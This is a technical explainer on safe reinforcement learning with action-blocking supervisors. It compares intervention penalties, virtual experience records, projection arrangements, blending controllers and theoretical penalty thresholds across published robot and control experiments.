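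Alshiekh and colleagues tried these variants on robots in grid worlds. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty found the best path. Agents that submitted one action or received penalties settled on worse paths. But in a 9-by-9 grid with bombs, an agent with three ranked actions and penalties reached the maximum reward, while an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions did not. These results suggest that a penalty can reduce performance but doesn't have to. Both problems are small, though, and the agent keeps a separate value for every state and action instead of estimating values with a network.

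### Safe DDPG, step by step

Li and colleagues' 2019 design combines several of these elements and builds on *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm with an actor and a critic. The actor outputs a single action rather than a set of probabilities.

A conventional *nominal controller*, tuned in advance, calculates a force for the suspension from the current state, and the agent learns an adjustment to that force. The supervisor stores a set of pairs, each made up of a state and a plan of N adjustments. A pair belongs to the set if the suspension stays within its limits throughout the plan and the nominal controller can then keep it there unaided.

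The set allows for both bumps and random roughness in the road. The limits must hold for every bump up to an assumed size, but only with a chosen probability under random roughness. The calculation also assumes that bumps are rare enough for the effect of one to die away before the next. The supervisor's guarantee is therefore weaker than that of the Robust Action Governor.

One step of training runs as follows.

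1. The actor's output, after noise and clipping, is the desired action, *a*. Successive noise values resemble each other, so the agent explores by pushing in one direction for a while instead of jittering.
2. The supervisor looks for the cheapest safe way to continue. It solves: minimise |u₁| + |u₂| + … + |u_{N−1}|, subject to (x, a, u₁, …, u_{N−1}) lying in the stored set. Here x is the current state and u₁ to u_{N−1} are the later adjustments.
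3. If a solution exists, *a* is admissible, and the minimum is the effort E in the reward.
4. If there is no solution, *a* is inadmissible, and the supervisor draws a random substitute from the admissible actions.
5. The algorithm stores the executed action with its ordinary reward and the state that follows, x′.
6. After an intervention, the algorithm stores a second record, (x, a, −G, x′), which links the refused action to the penalty.
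7. The actor and critic train on a random sample from the buffer.

The optimisation in the second step therefore checks whether the action is admissible and, if so, measures how much effort the action leaves for later. Because the stored set has flat sides and the state and desired action are already known, the optimisation is a *linear programme*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

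Li and colleagues choose the substitute by *hit-and-run sampling*. The method starts from any admissible plan and picks a random direction in the space of plans. It then finds how far it can move in that direction before leaving the admissible set, and moves a random fraction of that distance. After a number of repetitions, the supervisor executes the first adjustment in the resulting plan.

With enough repetitions, the standard version of this method samples all admissible plans evenly. Some first adjustments come up more often than others because they have more safe continuations and so appear in more plans. Choosing at random lets the agent try a variety of admissible actions, whereas projection would keep returning it to the edge of the admissible set.

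### A record of something that never happened

Li and colleagues call the second record a *virtual experience*, because the suspension never carried out the refused action. They argue that the agent could not learn a safe policy without it, because the buffer would contain only admissible actions and the agent could never lower its estimates for the others.

The critic still estimates the value of an inadmissible action by extrapolating from nearby admissible ones. If the ride gets softer as actions approach the inadmissible one, the estimate may be too high, and the actor will move towards that action. The supervisor will block the request and store the substitute action, so the mistaken estimate goes uncorrected. The agent can repeat this throughout training without a violation, then cause one as soon as the supervisor is removed.

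The virtual record corrects the estimate in a particular way. When the critic trains on it, the target value for the refused action is:

−G + γ Q(x′, π(x′))

The second term is the discounted value of following the current policy π from x′, the safe state that the substitute action led to. The target therefore combines a penalty for the agent's original action with the value of a state reached by the substitute.

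Suppose each ordinary step gives a reward of −0.04 and γ is 0.99, so the future from a safe state is worth about −4. The executed action is then also worth about −4, while the target for the refused action is about −104. The whole gap comes from G. The record contains nothing about the state the refused action would have produced, so the penalty is the only information about the danger.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) completes such a record differently, by treating an intervention as the end of the run for the policy. The policy receives a reward of −1 and enters an *absorbing state*, which it never leaves, so nothing that happens after the substitution counts towards the refused action.

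The effect of ending the run after a refused action depends on the sign of the ordinary rewards. Where they are positive, the refused action also deprives the agent of all the reward it could have earned later. Where they are negative at every step, as in the suspension task, ending the run would spare the agent the rest of them, and the penalty would have to outweigh that benefit. Hamilton and colleagues guard against a similar problem in their pendulum task, where a violation ends the run, by adding 5 to the reward at each step so that the agent has no incentive to fail early.

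Hamilton and colleagues also describe a version, as yet untested, that stores the refused action with an estimate of what it would have done. For the braking car, the record for +1 would contain a predicted state 14.9 m from the obstacle at 10.5 m/s. This is closer to the truth than the safe state, but the car has not hit anything yet, so the predicted reward may look normal. The agent then learns that the action is bad only if its critic already gives the predicted state a low value, and the supervisor keeps the car from ever visiting such states.

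### The suspension experiment

Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated quarter-car, which is one wheel and the share of the car's body above it. The road was randomly rough, with occasional jumps representing potholes and speed bumps. Each episode lasted 500 steps, and G was 100.

One agent had trouble learning to be both comfortable and safe, because violations usually came from several jumps in quick succession. They therefore trained two:

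- The comfort agent had an effort weight α of 0.2 and could explore adjustments from −2 to 2.
- The cautious agent had an α of 0.5 and a range of −1 to 1. It also received a signal that told it whether there had been a jump on the previous step.

A combined controller used the cautious agent after a jump and the comfort agent otherwise. Training lasted 100 episodes, with the supervisor on. The final test covered 500 episodes with the supervisor off and used the same simulated roads for every controller.

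| Controller | Violation rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort agent | 1.9% | −16.04 |
| Cautious agent | 0.0% | −24.01 |
| Combined | 0.0% | −23.14 |
| Nominal controller alone | 1.8% | −23.61 |

Returns closer to zero are better. The comfort agent's return was about a third closer to zero than the nominal controller's, but the agent was no safer. The difference between 1.9% and 1.8% is less than one episode in 500. The cautious agent had no violations and a slightly worse return than the nominal controller. The combined controller was safer than the nominal one, but its return was only 2% better, so it lost most of the comfort agent's gain.

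The comfort agent had looked safe during training. After every five training episodes, Li and colleagues tested it on five episodes without the supervisor, and it had no violations in these tests from the twentieth training episode onwards. But an agent that has violations in 1.9% of episodes would pass a five-episode test about 91% of the time. Even if an agent has no violations in the larger test of 500 episodes, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%.

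The penalty G was between 2,000 and 3,000 times what the agent ordinarily lost per step, since returns of −16 to −24 over 500 steps imply a loss of about 0.03 to 0.05 a step. A single refused request therefore reduced the return by as much as four to six episodes of normal driving. Even so, the comfort agent still broke the limits occasionally once it was on its own.

The average returns leave out every episode with a violation, which favours controllers that fail. Li and colleagues also define the return as the sum of the rewards, which include the effort term, weighted differently for each agent. If the test figures also include this term, they do not compare comfort alone.

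The experiment also does not show which part of the design made the cautious agent safe, because that agent differed from the comfort agent in its effort weight, range of actions and jump signal all at once. Li and colleagues did not report a version without the virtual records, so they support their claim that the agent needs these records with reasoning rather than a comparison. The results come from a simulation of one system, and Li and colleagues left tests on the physical suspension rig for future work.

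## Why penalise an action that was already blocked?

An agent receives an intervention penalty after the supervisor has already prevented the harm, such as a tank overflowing or a car hitting something. The penalty therefore makes that step no safer, and it adds a term to the reward that is unrelated to the task. Agents can learn without it, as the cruise-control agent of Li and colleagues did. The case for the penalty therefore depends on whether it helps the agent learn.

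### The flat critic

In the braking example, the supervisor executes −0.95 m/s² whenever the agent requests anything higher. Suppose the best action in this state is −2 m/s², with a value of 10, and the value of other admissible actions falls with the square of their distance from −2. A perfectly trained critic would give the following estimates without a penalty and with a squared-distance penalty of weight 1.

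| Desired acceleration (m/s²) | Executed | Value without penalty | Value with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| −0.95 | −0.95 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0 | −0.95 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| +1 | −0.95 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| +3 | −0.95 | 8.9 | −6.7 |

Without the penalty, every request above the limit has the same value because the car responds to each in the same way. The actor improves by following the slope of the critic's estimates, but that slope is zero at +1, so the actor can keep requesting +1 throughout training. The supervisor will then brake at −0.95 every time, although −2 would earn more reward.

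With the penalty, the estimate at +1 falls at a rate of 3.9 per unit as the request rises, so the actor lowers its request. This slope shrinks to zero at the limit of −0.95, where the curve has a corner. But a neural network tends to round off the corner, so in practice the actor can move past it, and the ordinary reward then guides it to −2. An agent that settles there incurs no penalty.

The flat stretch is not always a problem. Suppose the reward favours speed, so that +1 would be the best action if the obstacle weren't there. The best admissible action is then −0.95, which is what the supervisor executes when the agent requests +1. The critic is as flat as before, but the agent loses no reward while the supervisor stays on. The penalty helps most when the best action lies well inside the limit and the agent's requests lie outside it.

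In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf and colleagues call this effect of action aliasing a flat-lining critic. They prove that it occurs whenever a supervisor projects onto a convex set of admissible actions, meaning one with no dents or holes. All inadmissible actions on a line running straight out from the set's edge project to the same point, so they have the same value.

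When an action has several components, such as the two thrusts of a simple quadrotor, the critic is flat only in the direction straight out from the edge of the admissible set. It can still slope along the edge, so the actor can improve in that direction. At a corner of the set, a wedge of inadmissible actions projects to a single point, so the critic is flat in every direction inside the wedge.

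### Supervising the environment or the policy

A designer can connect a projecting supervisor to the learning algorithm in two ways, and aliasing affects them differently.

*Environment-side* supervision is the protected environment described earlier. The agent does not observe the projection, and the critic learns the value of desired actions, as in the table above. The learning algorithm needs no changes.

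In *policy-side* supervision, the projection becomes the last layer of the policy network. The policy then outputs only admissible actions, and the critic learns the value of executed actions. To train the policy, the algorithm has to calculate how a small change in the desired action would change the executed one, which means differentiating the solution of the supervisor's optimisation problem.

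Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same optimal value in every state. In each, the state leads to a desired action, the projection turns this into an executed action, and the machine responds. The arrangements differ only in whether the projection counts as part of the agent or part of the environment, so any safe policy in one has a counterpart in the other that earns the same return. But Markgraf and colleagues point out that this result offers limited practical guidance, because algorithms rarely find optimal policies when states and actions are continuous.

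For some algorithms the two arrangements also learn in exactly the same way. Advantage Actor Critic (A2C) has a policy that draws its actions at random from a learned distribution, and a critic that estimates the value of states but not of actions. It judges each action by a quantity built from terms of the form

δ = r + γV(x′) − V(x)

where r is the reward, V the estimated value, x the current state and x′ the next one. A positive δ means that the step turned out better than expected. No action appears in the formula, so it makes no difference whether the critic belongs to a world of desired actions or of executed ones. The policy update uses the probability of the desired action in both cases. Two A2C agents with the same starting parameters, one in each arrangement, therefore make identical updates throughout training.

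Aliasing affects A2C too, because all requests that project to the same point still look equally good. But some of A2C's random choices fall inside the limit, where different actions have different outcomes. Such choices become rare if the policy has drifted far outside the limit.

The arrangements do differ for algorithms with a deterministic policy, which outputs a single action for each state. Markgraf and colleagues use one such algorithm, TD3, a refinement of DDPG. Under policy-side supervision, the critic is no longer flat, because it learns only about admissible actions, but the projection is flat for inadmissible ones. In the car example, the executed action is the desired action or −0.95, whichever is lower. Raising the desired action by 0.1 raises the executed action by 0.1 below the limit but has no effect above it, so the derivative there is zero. The algorithm multiplies the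 critic's slope by this derivative, and the product is zero however steep the critic is.

This zero is exact, whereas the flatness of an environment-side critic depends on how well the critic has learned. If the network fits the plateau imperfectly, the remaining slope may be enough to move the actor. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more damage under policy-side supervision.

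They illustrated both problems with a quadrotor in one fixed state. They trained a critic on random actions, then let a deterministic policy take 50 improvement steps. Without a supervisor, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With environment-side supervision, the policy's action never entered the admissible set, and even its projected action was not the best one. With policy-side supervision, the policy made no progress straight towards the admissible set and also missed the best action.

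### Three repairs

Under environment-side supervision, the usual fix is a reward penalty, here the squared distance multiplied by a weight w. The critic adds up future penalties along with future rewards, so a desired action loses value for its own discrepancy and for any later interventions it makes likely. For the braking car, an admissible request that leaves barely enough room to stop still loses value if the agent tends to request inadmissible actions on the following steps.

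The same reward penalty can't repair policy-side supervision. It would change the critic's estimates, but the algorithm would still multiply their slope by zero.

One alternative is a *per-sample loss*. The algorithm adds the squared discrepancy to the policy's loss, bypassing the critic. This pulls each desired action towards its projection. The pull doesn't account for later steps, and it stops at the edge of the admissible set, so it can't lead the policy to a better action inside.

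Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic* instead. This is the second of the two critics mentioned earlier, and its training target is

w‖a_desired − a_executed‖² + γ × (estimated future penalties from the next state)

The policy follows the task critic's slope through the projection but the penalty critic's slope directly, so the penalty slope does not vanish outside the limit. In the fixed-state illustration, this moved the policy into the interior of the admissible set. For A2C, the penalty critic is equivalent to a reward penalty.

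### Four tasks and four weights

Markgraf and colleagues tested these versions on four simulated tasks. Two were balancing tasks, one with a pendulum and one with a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. In the *seeker* task, a point-like robot had to reach a goal with at least one obstacle in the way. In the energy task, the agent ran a battery and a heat pump to keep the temperature comfortable and the electricity bill low.

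They trained each version seven times with each weight and tested every trained agent on ten random seeds, with the supervisor still on. They had tuned the algorithms' other settings on agents without a supervisor and kept those settings throughout. The table gives the average return for the reward penalty with environment-side supervision. Values closer to zero are better.

| Task and algorithm | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
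|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
| Pendulum, A2C | −177.1 | −32.9 | −24.6 | −114.2 | −156.4 |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| Quadrotor, A2C | −66.1 | −50.5 | −52.8 | −50.3 | −51.5 |
| Seeker, TD3 | −34.2 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −39.1 | −48.1 |
| Seeker, A2C | −19.5 | −22.0 | −41.3 | −50.2 | −56.1 |
| Energy, TD3 | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |
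| Energy, A2C | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.9 | −13.7 | −13.4 |

The penalty helped most clearly with A2C on the pendulum. Without a penalty, the supervisor intervened 170 times per test episode, and the agent hardly learned to balance. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the supervisor intervened about once every two episodes, and the return improved from −177 to −25. The safe set is centred on the upright position that the agent is trying to reach, so the best action is usually admissible, and a flat critic should hurt most in this situation.

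The quadrotor results fit the same explanation. Without a penalty, the supervisor intervened about 195 to 200 times per episode for both algorithms, and both did better with one. For TD3 with a penalty weight of 2, interventions fell from 194 to 46. Return rose only modestly, though, by less than the spread between individual test results.

TD3 on the pendulum did not have this problem. Without any penalty, the supervisor intervened only once in about a hundred episodes. Adding a penalty made the return worse at every weight, and about four times as bad at a weight of 2. At that weight the trained agent incurred no penalties, but it probably had during training, when exploration noise pushed the actions it requested over the limit. Those penalties would have encouraged it to stay further from the limit than the task required.

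In the energy task, TD3 with a penalty weight of 1 reduced interventions from 17 per episode to zero, but its average return fell from −16 to −23. A penalty can therefore reduce interventions as intended and still leave the agent with a worse policy for the task.

The results differed again on the seeker task, where the shortest safe route passes close to obstacles, so the best actions lie on or near the edge of the admissible set. A weight of 0.1 slightly lowered A2C's return. Larger weights lowered it much further and increased interventions from 57 per episode without a penalty to 97 with a weight of 0.5. With weights of 1 and 2, there were exactly 100 interventions in every test episode, which suggests that the supervisor was overriding the agent on every step. These agents seem to have failed to learn the task rather than become too cautious. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty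 to the conflict between safety and performance in this environment, and note that A2C already did well there without a penalty.

The A2C results for the energy task may be unreliable. In theory, the reward penalty and the penalty critic should give identical results, but their published averages differ on this task, though they match exactly on the other three. The per-sample results listed for A2C on this task are also identical to those listed for TD3, which looks like a copying error.

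For TD3, the next table compares both arrangements, using the best of the four weights for each repair.

| Task | Environment-side, no penalty | Environment-side, reward penalty | Policy-side, no repair | Policy-side, per-sample loss | Policy-side, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
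| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a repair, policy-side supervision was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and several of its training runs never converged. This agrees with the prediction that an exact zero does more harm than an imperfectly flat critic. Both repairs improved policy-side supervision on every task. The per-sample loss did better on the seeker task, where stopping at the edge is no handicap, and the penalty critic did better on the other three. In statistical tests, at least one repaired policy-side version always matched or beat the environment-side agent with a penalty.

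This comparison slightly favours the repaired versions. The weight for each was chosen from four options using the same test returns that appear in the table, whereas the unmodified agents had one attempt. Even so, the reward penalty did not help TD3 on the pendulum or in the energy task.

Training with policy-side supervision also took about 3.5 times as long as with environment-side supervision on the seeker task, 6 times as long on the pendulum and 12 times as long on the quadrotor and energy tasks, because the algorithm had to differentiate the projection. A reward penalty added no measurable training time. Markgraf and colleagues regard the environment-side agent with no penalty as a strong baseline where a suitable penalty weight is hard to find.

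### The case for leaving the penalty out

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defends training with no safety term in the reward. It proves that an agent can reach the best safe performance while knowing nothing about the supervisor, contrary to the common belief that a supervisor limits what an agent can eventually achieve.

The proof requires a *perfect* supervisor, which leaves admissible requests unchanged and replaces inadmissible ones with admissible actions. Here the safe set is the largest possible one. The replacement can be any admissible action and need not be a projection of the agent's request.

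The argument compares the agent's options in each state. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the supervisor executes when the agent requests a. Then, for any estimate V of the value of later states:

max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′)] = max over admissible a of [r(s, a) + γ E V(s′)]

E is the average over possible next states s′. The left side is the best the agent can do by requesting any action from a supervised machine. The right side is the best it could do by choosing directly from the admissible actions. They are equal because the supervisor turns every request into an admissible action, and the agent can obtain any admissible action by requesting it. Since this holds in every state, the two problems have the same optimal value.

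So if the agent's policy comes within ε of the best return in the supervised environment, the policy and supervisor together come within ε of the best safe policy's return. Oh and colleagues also show that the system stays safe throughout training, and that an algorithm proven to converge in ordinary environments also converges in the supervised one.

For the result to hold, training must start inside the safe set, the environment must not change over time, and rewards must be bounded. The algorithm's requirements, such as enough exploration, must still be met once the supervisor is in place. The supervisor must also be as permissive as possible. If the designer of the car's supervisor underestimates how strong the brakes are and sets the limit at −1.55 instead of −0.95, the agent can at best learn the optimal policy for the tighter limit.

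Oh and colleagues ran their experiments on a simulated two-wheeled robot from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. One task was to drive to a goal between pillars, and the other was to drive as fast as possible around a circle inside a walled square. The agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm with a stochastic policy. The supervisors relied on a learned safety estimate and a learned fallback controller. One compared the estimate with a threshold. The other simulated the requested action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepted the action only if the robot could come almost to a halt without a violation.

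Across five random seeds, the simulating supervisor allowed no violations, and the threshold supervisor allowed fewer than either comparison method without a supervisor. The agents with a supervisor matched or exceeded the final returns of those without one. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating supervisor learned considerably faster than the others and ended with the highest return.

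Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, apply the theorem to a supervisor that is itself a neural network. For any requested action, the network outputs a correction. Its training objective combines the squared discrepancy with a penalty for predicted harm. The discrepancy thus penalises the supervisor, which learns to change requests as little as it can, while the agent's policy learns from the task reward alone. Zhang and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't extend to their system, because the learned supervisor is only approximately perfect.

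They first tested it on a point that the agent pushes along a line. The point must stay between −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2, so the agent would earn more by breaking the limits. Training with the supervisor led to no violations from starting states where safety was possible, and the return of −220.6 was close to the theoretical best of −219.4. When they trained the policy without the supervisor and added it afterwards, the return fell to −230.5 and 2.5 per cent of episodes had violations. On a circle task from the same family as the one above, the same change reduced the return from 19.2 to 9.0. An agent evidently benefits from experiencing the supervisor's corrections during training, even without a penalty.

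In the largest test, a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints had to walk while keeping every part of its body out of a protected area. The supervised robot was safe in 99.95 per cent of episodes, compared with 80 per cent for an unsupervised one, and earned 97 per cent of the unsupervised robot's return.

### An optimum in principle and a policy in practice

These results are consistent with the account of the flat critic. Markgraf and colleagues also prove that the supervised problem, without a penalty, has the right optimum. The theorem of Oh and colleagues applies to a policy that is already close to optimal in the supervised environment. It does not guarantee that a neural network following local slopes will reach such a policy, and they leave the speed of learning to future work. On the pendulum, A2C without a penalty did not reach one, even though the supervised problem had a good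 solution. At the end of training, the supervisor was overriding the agent 170 times an episode.

In the ideal case, even a tiny penalty leaves the best safe policy optimal, because that policy never requests an inadmissible action and so is never penalised. The two sides therefore agree on which policy the agent should learn. They disagree on whether the agent needs the penalty to help it learn that policy, and the answer seems to depend on the task and the algorithm.

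Several features of the experiments without a penalty made one less necessary. The line and circle tasks both reward the agent for pressing against the limits, so the best admissible action is often at the edge, where a small overstep does little harm. SAC and PPO (the algorithm behind *FAITH*) also choose actions at random, so some of the actions they request fall within the limit and others beyond it.

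The type of supervisor may matter too. Oh and colleagues replace a refused action with the fallback controller's choice instead of the closest admissible action. For a car whose reward favours speed, full braking at −3 is much worse than −0.95. An agent that oversteps therefore loses ordinary reward, so the substitution works like a fixed penalty. The critic's estimate is still flat beyond the limit, but lower than just inside it.

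Neither Oh and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared their agents with ones that trained through the same supervisor and also received an intervention penalty. The penalised agents in *FAITH* had no supervisor and lost reward for harm itself, so their difficulties are evidence against violation penalties rather than intervention penalties. These experiments show that some agents do well without an intervention penalty, but not that they would have done worse with one. Markgraf and colleagues did compare supervised agents with and without the penalty, and found that it clearly helped in some cases, did little in others and sometimes did serious damage.

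### Blending instead of blocking

A designer can also try to remove the flat stretch by changing how the supervisor intervenes. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, argue that a supervisor that switches abruptly to a safe controller gives the agent little to learn from, because the executed action then no longer depends on the policy at all. Their system, AutoSafe, mixes the two actions instead:

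a_executed = (1 − λ) a_desired + λ a_safe

The mixing weight λ is 0 when the system is well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at the boundary. It depends on a safety margin Δ, which runs from 1 in the interior to 0 at the boundary, and on a sharpness p:

λ = (exp(p(1 − Δ)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

Halfway to the boundary, λ is about 0.38 if the sharpness p is 1, but only about 0.08 if p is 5. A higher sharpness therefore delays the intervention. The agent learns p, within set bounds, along with the rest of its policy.

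Suppose the braking car is halfway to the boundary, p is 1 and the safe controller always brakes at −3. A request of +1 then becomes −0.51, and a request of +3 becomes 0.73. Because different requests have different results, there is no aliasing and the actor has a gradient to follow. The mixing also shrinks the exploration noise, to about 62 per cent of its normal size in this example, so the agent explores more cautiously as the danger grows.

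Aliasing returns at the boundary because, when the monitor detects an imminent violation, AutoSafe sets λ to 1 and the safe controller takes over completely. This hard switch provides the safety guarantee, and the blending is meant to make the switch rare.

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with seven other methods, using SAC and five random seeds. The most informative comparison is with SimplexRL, which uses the same kind of safe controller but switches to it abruptly.

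| Task | Abrupt switching: return | Violations | AutoSafe: return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 17.5 | 50 | 740.8 | 0 |
| Navigating with a four-legged robot | 1880.5 | 0.2 | 2015.2 | 0 |

The difference is very large for the quadrotor. For the four-legged robot, it is small compared with the variation between runs. Abrupt switching was slightly better at regulating glucose.

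A further experiment varied how much the task conflicted with the safe controller. The controller always steered the cart towards position 0, while the agent had to hold it at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m. With abrupt switching and a target of 0.1 or 0.2 m, interventions became less frequent at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps. At around the same time, the critic's errors rose sharply and learning stalled. With blending, the agent kept reducing its reliance on the safe controller for all three targets. It also learned a higher sharpness when the conflict was greater, which delayed the safe controller's influence.

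These results support the claim that abrupt intervention can obstruct learning. They don't establish that blending is better than a penalty, since none of the seven other methods combines an abrupt supervisor with an intervention penalty. Blending also has drawbacks that a penalty avoids. It needs a safe controller that supplies a sensible action in every state, and it alters requested actions that were already admissible. A poor or overly cautious safe controller can therefore hinder the agent well before it reaches the boundary. Cao and colleagues also ran AutoSafe on a physical cart and pole, where it learned while making 50 decisions a second. Over three runs, its performance improved and the safe controller's share of control declined.

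## How large must the penalty be in theory?

Markgraf and colleagues chose their penalty weights by trying four values. In theory, the size needed depends on whether the supervisor blocks the actions it penalises. If it always blocks them, any positive penalty ensures that every optimal policy requests only admissible actions. Without blocking, the penalty must exceed what the agent gains from a violation, and in some problems no finite penalty is large enough.

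### When the supervisor is always on

The following argument is not from a published source, though it resembles the one Oh and colleagues use for agents without a penalty. For any policy π, we can construct a second policy, π′, that directly requests whatever action the supervisor would have executed for π. For example, if π requests +1 and the supervisor brakes at −0.95, π′ requests −0.95.

The supervisor leaves the requests of π′ alone because they are already admissible. The machine therefore passes through the same states and earns the same ordinary reward under both policies. Only the penalty differs. Write J(π) for the expected ordinary return with the supervisor on, D(π) for the expected discounted sum of the discrepancies, and α for the penalty weight:

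penalised return of π = J(π) − αD(π)

penalised return of π′ = J(π)

If π ever makes an inadmissible request, D(π) is positive and π′ does strictly better, so π can't be optimal. Every optimal policy therefore requests only admissible actions in the states it reaches. The penalty doesn't change the best achievable return, because switching from π to π′ loses no reward.

Under a distance penalty with a weight of 0.001, the braking car loses 0.00195 for requesting +1, which is enough to break the tie between +1 and −0.95. The argument also holds for a constant or squared penalty, because it requires only that each inadmissible request receive a positive penalty.

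It does rest on several assumptions:

- **The supervisor never alters or penalises an admissible action.** AutoSafe, which blends the agent's action with a safe one, breaks this assumption. In the earlier example it turned a request of +1 into −0.51, but if the agent requests −0.51 directly, it gets about −1.45. The effort charge in the suspension design of Li and colleagues also falls on admissible actions, so it can change the best policy at any weight.
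- **The agent can represent π′.** Consider the robot that may not turn right twice in a row. A policy that sees only the current square can't tell when a right turn is inadmissible, so it can't imitate the supervisor. A policy that always adds noise can't reliably stay inside a limit either.
- **Nothing else in the return depends on the request.** SAC adds a bonus for randomness, called an entropy bonus. An agent could earn more of it by scattering its requests across the inadmissible range, where they all have the same effect, and a very small penalty might not outweigh the bonus.
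- **The same future follows both requests.** This excludes designs that treat an intervention as the end of the run.

Even when all four hold, the size of the penalty matters to an agent that learns imperfectly. Suppose its penalised return falls short of the best possible by at most ε. Its ordinary return can't exceed the best, so the penalties it pays must account for no more than ε. This gives a bound, again from no published source:

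D(π) ≤ ε / α

With a constant penalty, D is the discounted number of interventions. An agent within 1 unit of the best return could still cause up to 100 interventions if the penalty α is 0.01, but at most one if α is 1. A tiny penalty therefore gives the right optimum, but an agent close to that optimum may still cause many interventions.

### When nothing blocks the action

Now suppose that an agent has to reach a goal and loses 1 point per step, without discounting. A safe route takes 20 steps and a forbidden shortcut takes 10. With a penalty p for using the shortcut, the two returns are −20 and −10 − p. The agent prefers the safe route only if p is greater than 10, the number of points the shortcut saves before the penalty, and is indifferent if p equals 10.

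If a supervisor blocked the entrance to the shortcut, a penalty of 0.01 would be enough, because the agent couldn't save any time by trying to enter.

Detection matters too. If a sensor catches only a quarter of the crossings, the expected return of the shortcut is −10 − p/4, and p has to exceed 40. In general:

penalty > gain from the violation / probability of the penalty

The designer also has to specify what counts as one violation. If each of the ten steps on the shortcut counts as a separate violation, a penalty above 1 per step is enough with perfect detection, or above 4 if the sensor detects a quarter of the steps.

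### The penalty as a detour

*Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) expresses the penalty as a multiple of the ordinary cost of a step, called the *penalty multiplier*, C_p. In a deterministic problem, C_p is the number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid an undesirable region.

To choose the penalty C_p, the designer finds, for each pair of labelled regions on the map, the shortest path between them that crosses as few undesirable regions as possible. C_p must be at least as large as the length of the longest of these paths. Entering an undesirable region is then penalised at least as heavily as a whole journey that avoids them, so the agent cannot gain by taking a shortcut through an undesirable region.

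For the example above, this rule gives a multiplier of at least 20, although a penalty just over 10 would be enough. The rule is more cautious because it also covers a forbidden route that is only one step long. Leahy and colleagues note that smaller values often work in practice and speed up learning. They add that a learning agent usually can't calculate C_p, because it doesn't know how its actions change the environment. The designer has to estimate the value or make it large.

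The same multiplier can rank several kinds of bad behaviour. With an ordinary step cost of 0.1 and a C_p of 20, the scheme produces these penalties:

| Behaviour | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.1 |
| Step through an undesirable region | 2 |
| Step through a region the agent must especially avoid | 40 |
| Stopping at the wrong kind of goal | 40 |
| Worst way of stopping | 800 |

The penalties for stopping in the wrong place are large so that, if every route to the goal crosses an undesirable region, the agent takes the route with the fewest crossings instead of giving up. Leahy and colleagues deliberately chose these penalties to put reaching the goal ahead of perfect safety.

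### Why late penalties must be larger

Discounting reduces the effect of a penalty that arrives late. A penalty p that arrives k steps after a decision is worth γᵏp at the time of the decision, so the designer has to divide the required amount by γᵏ. A penalty 100 steps away must be 2.7 times as large as an immediate one if γ = 0.99, and about 169 times as large if γ = 0.95.

Discounting also reduces the gain. In the shortcut example with γ = 0.99, the safe route has a discounted return of −18.2 and the shortcut −9.6, so the agent gains about 8.6 from the shortcut instead of 10. An immediate penalty of 8.7 would deter it. If an inspector discovers the crossing 100 steps after the decision, the penalty has to be about 23.7.

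Discounting can make it easier to set a large enough penalty if the penalty is immediate. A reward of −1 per step that continues for ever adds up to only −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 when γ is 0.99. An immediate penalty above 100 therefore outweighs a detour of any length.

### Safe value functions

The routes and gains in these examples are known. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) ask when a finite penalty works in general. They subtract a constant p from the reward whenever the system enters a failure state, but do not block any of the agent's actions. They call a value function *safe* if every policy optimal for it avoids failure from every state in the safe set and earns the best return of any policy that does so.

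They prove that a threshold p* exists, and that every penalty above it produces a safe value function. The main conditions are:

- the dynamics are deterministic;
- the ordinary reward is bounded;
- the system starts in the safe set, here the largest possible one;
- once failure has become unavoidable, it happens within some fixed time T.

When time runs in steps, a sufficient threshold is:

p* = [R_doomed (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_worst] / γᵀ

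R_doomed is the highest reward per step that the agent can earn once failure is unavoidable. R_leave is the highest reward for an action that leads to a state outside the safe set, and R_stay is the lowest reward for an action that leads to a state inside it. V_worst is the lowest value of the best safe policy in any safe state.

The bracketed terms compare the most the agent could gain on the way to failure with the least it could earn by staying safe. Dividing by γᵀ corrects for the delay before the penalty arrives.

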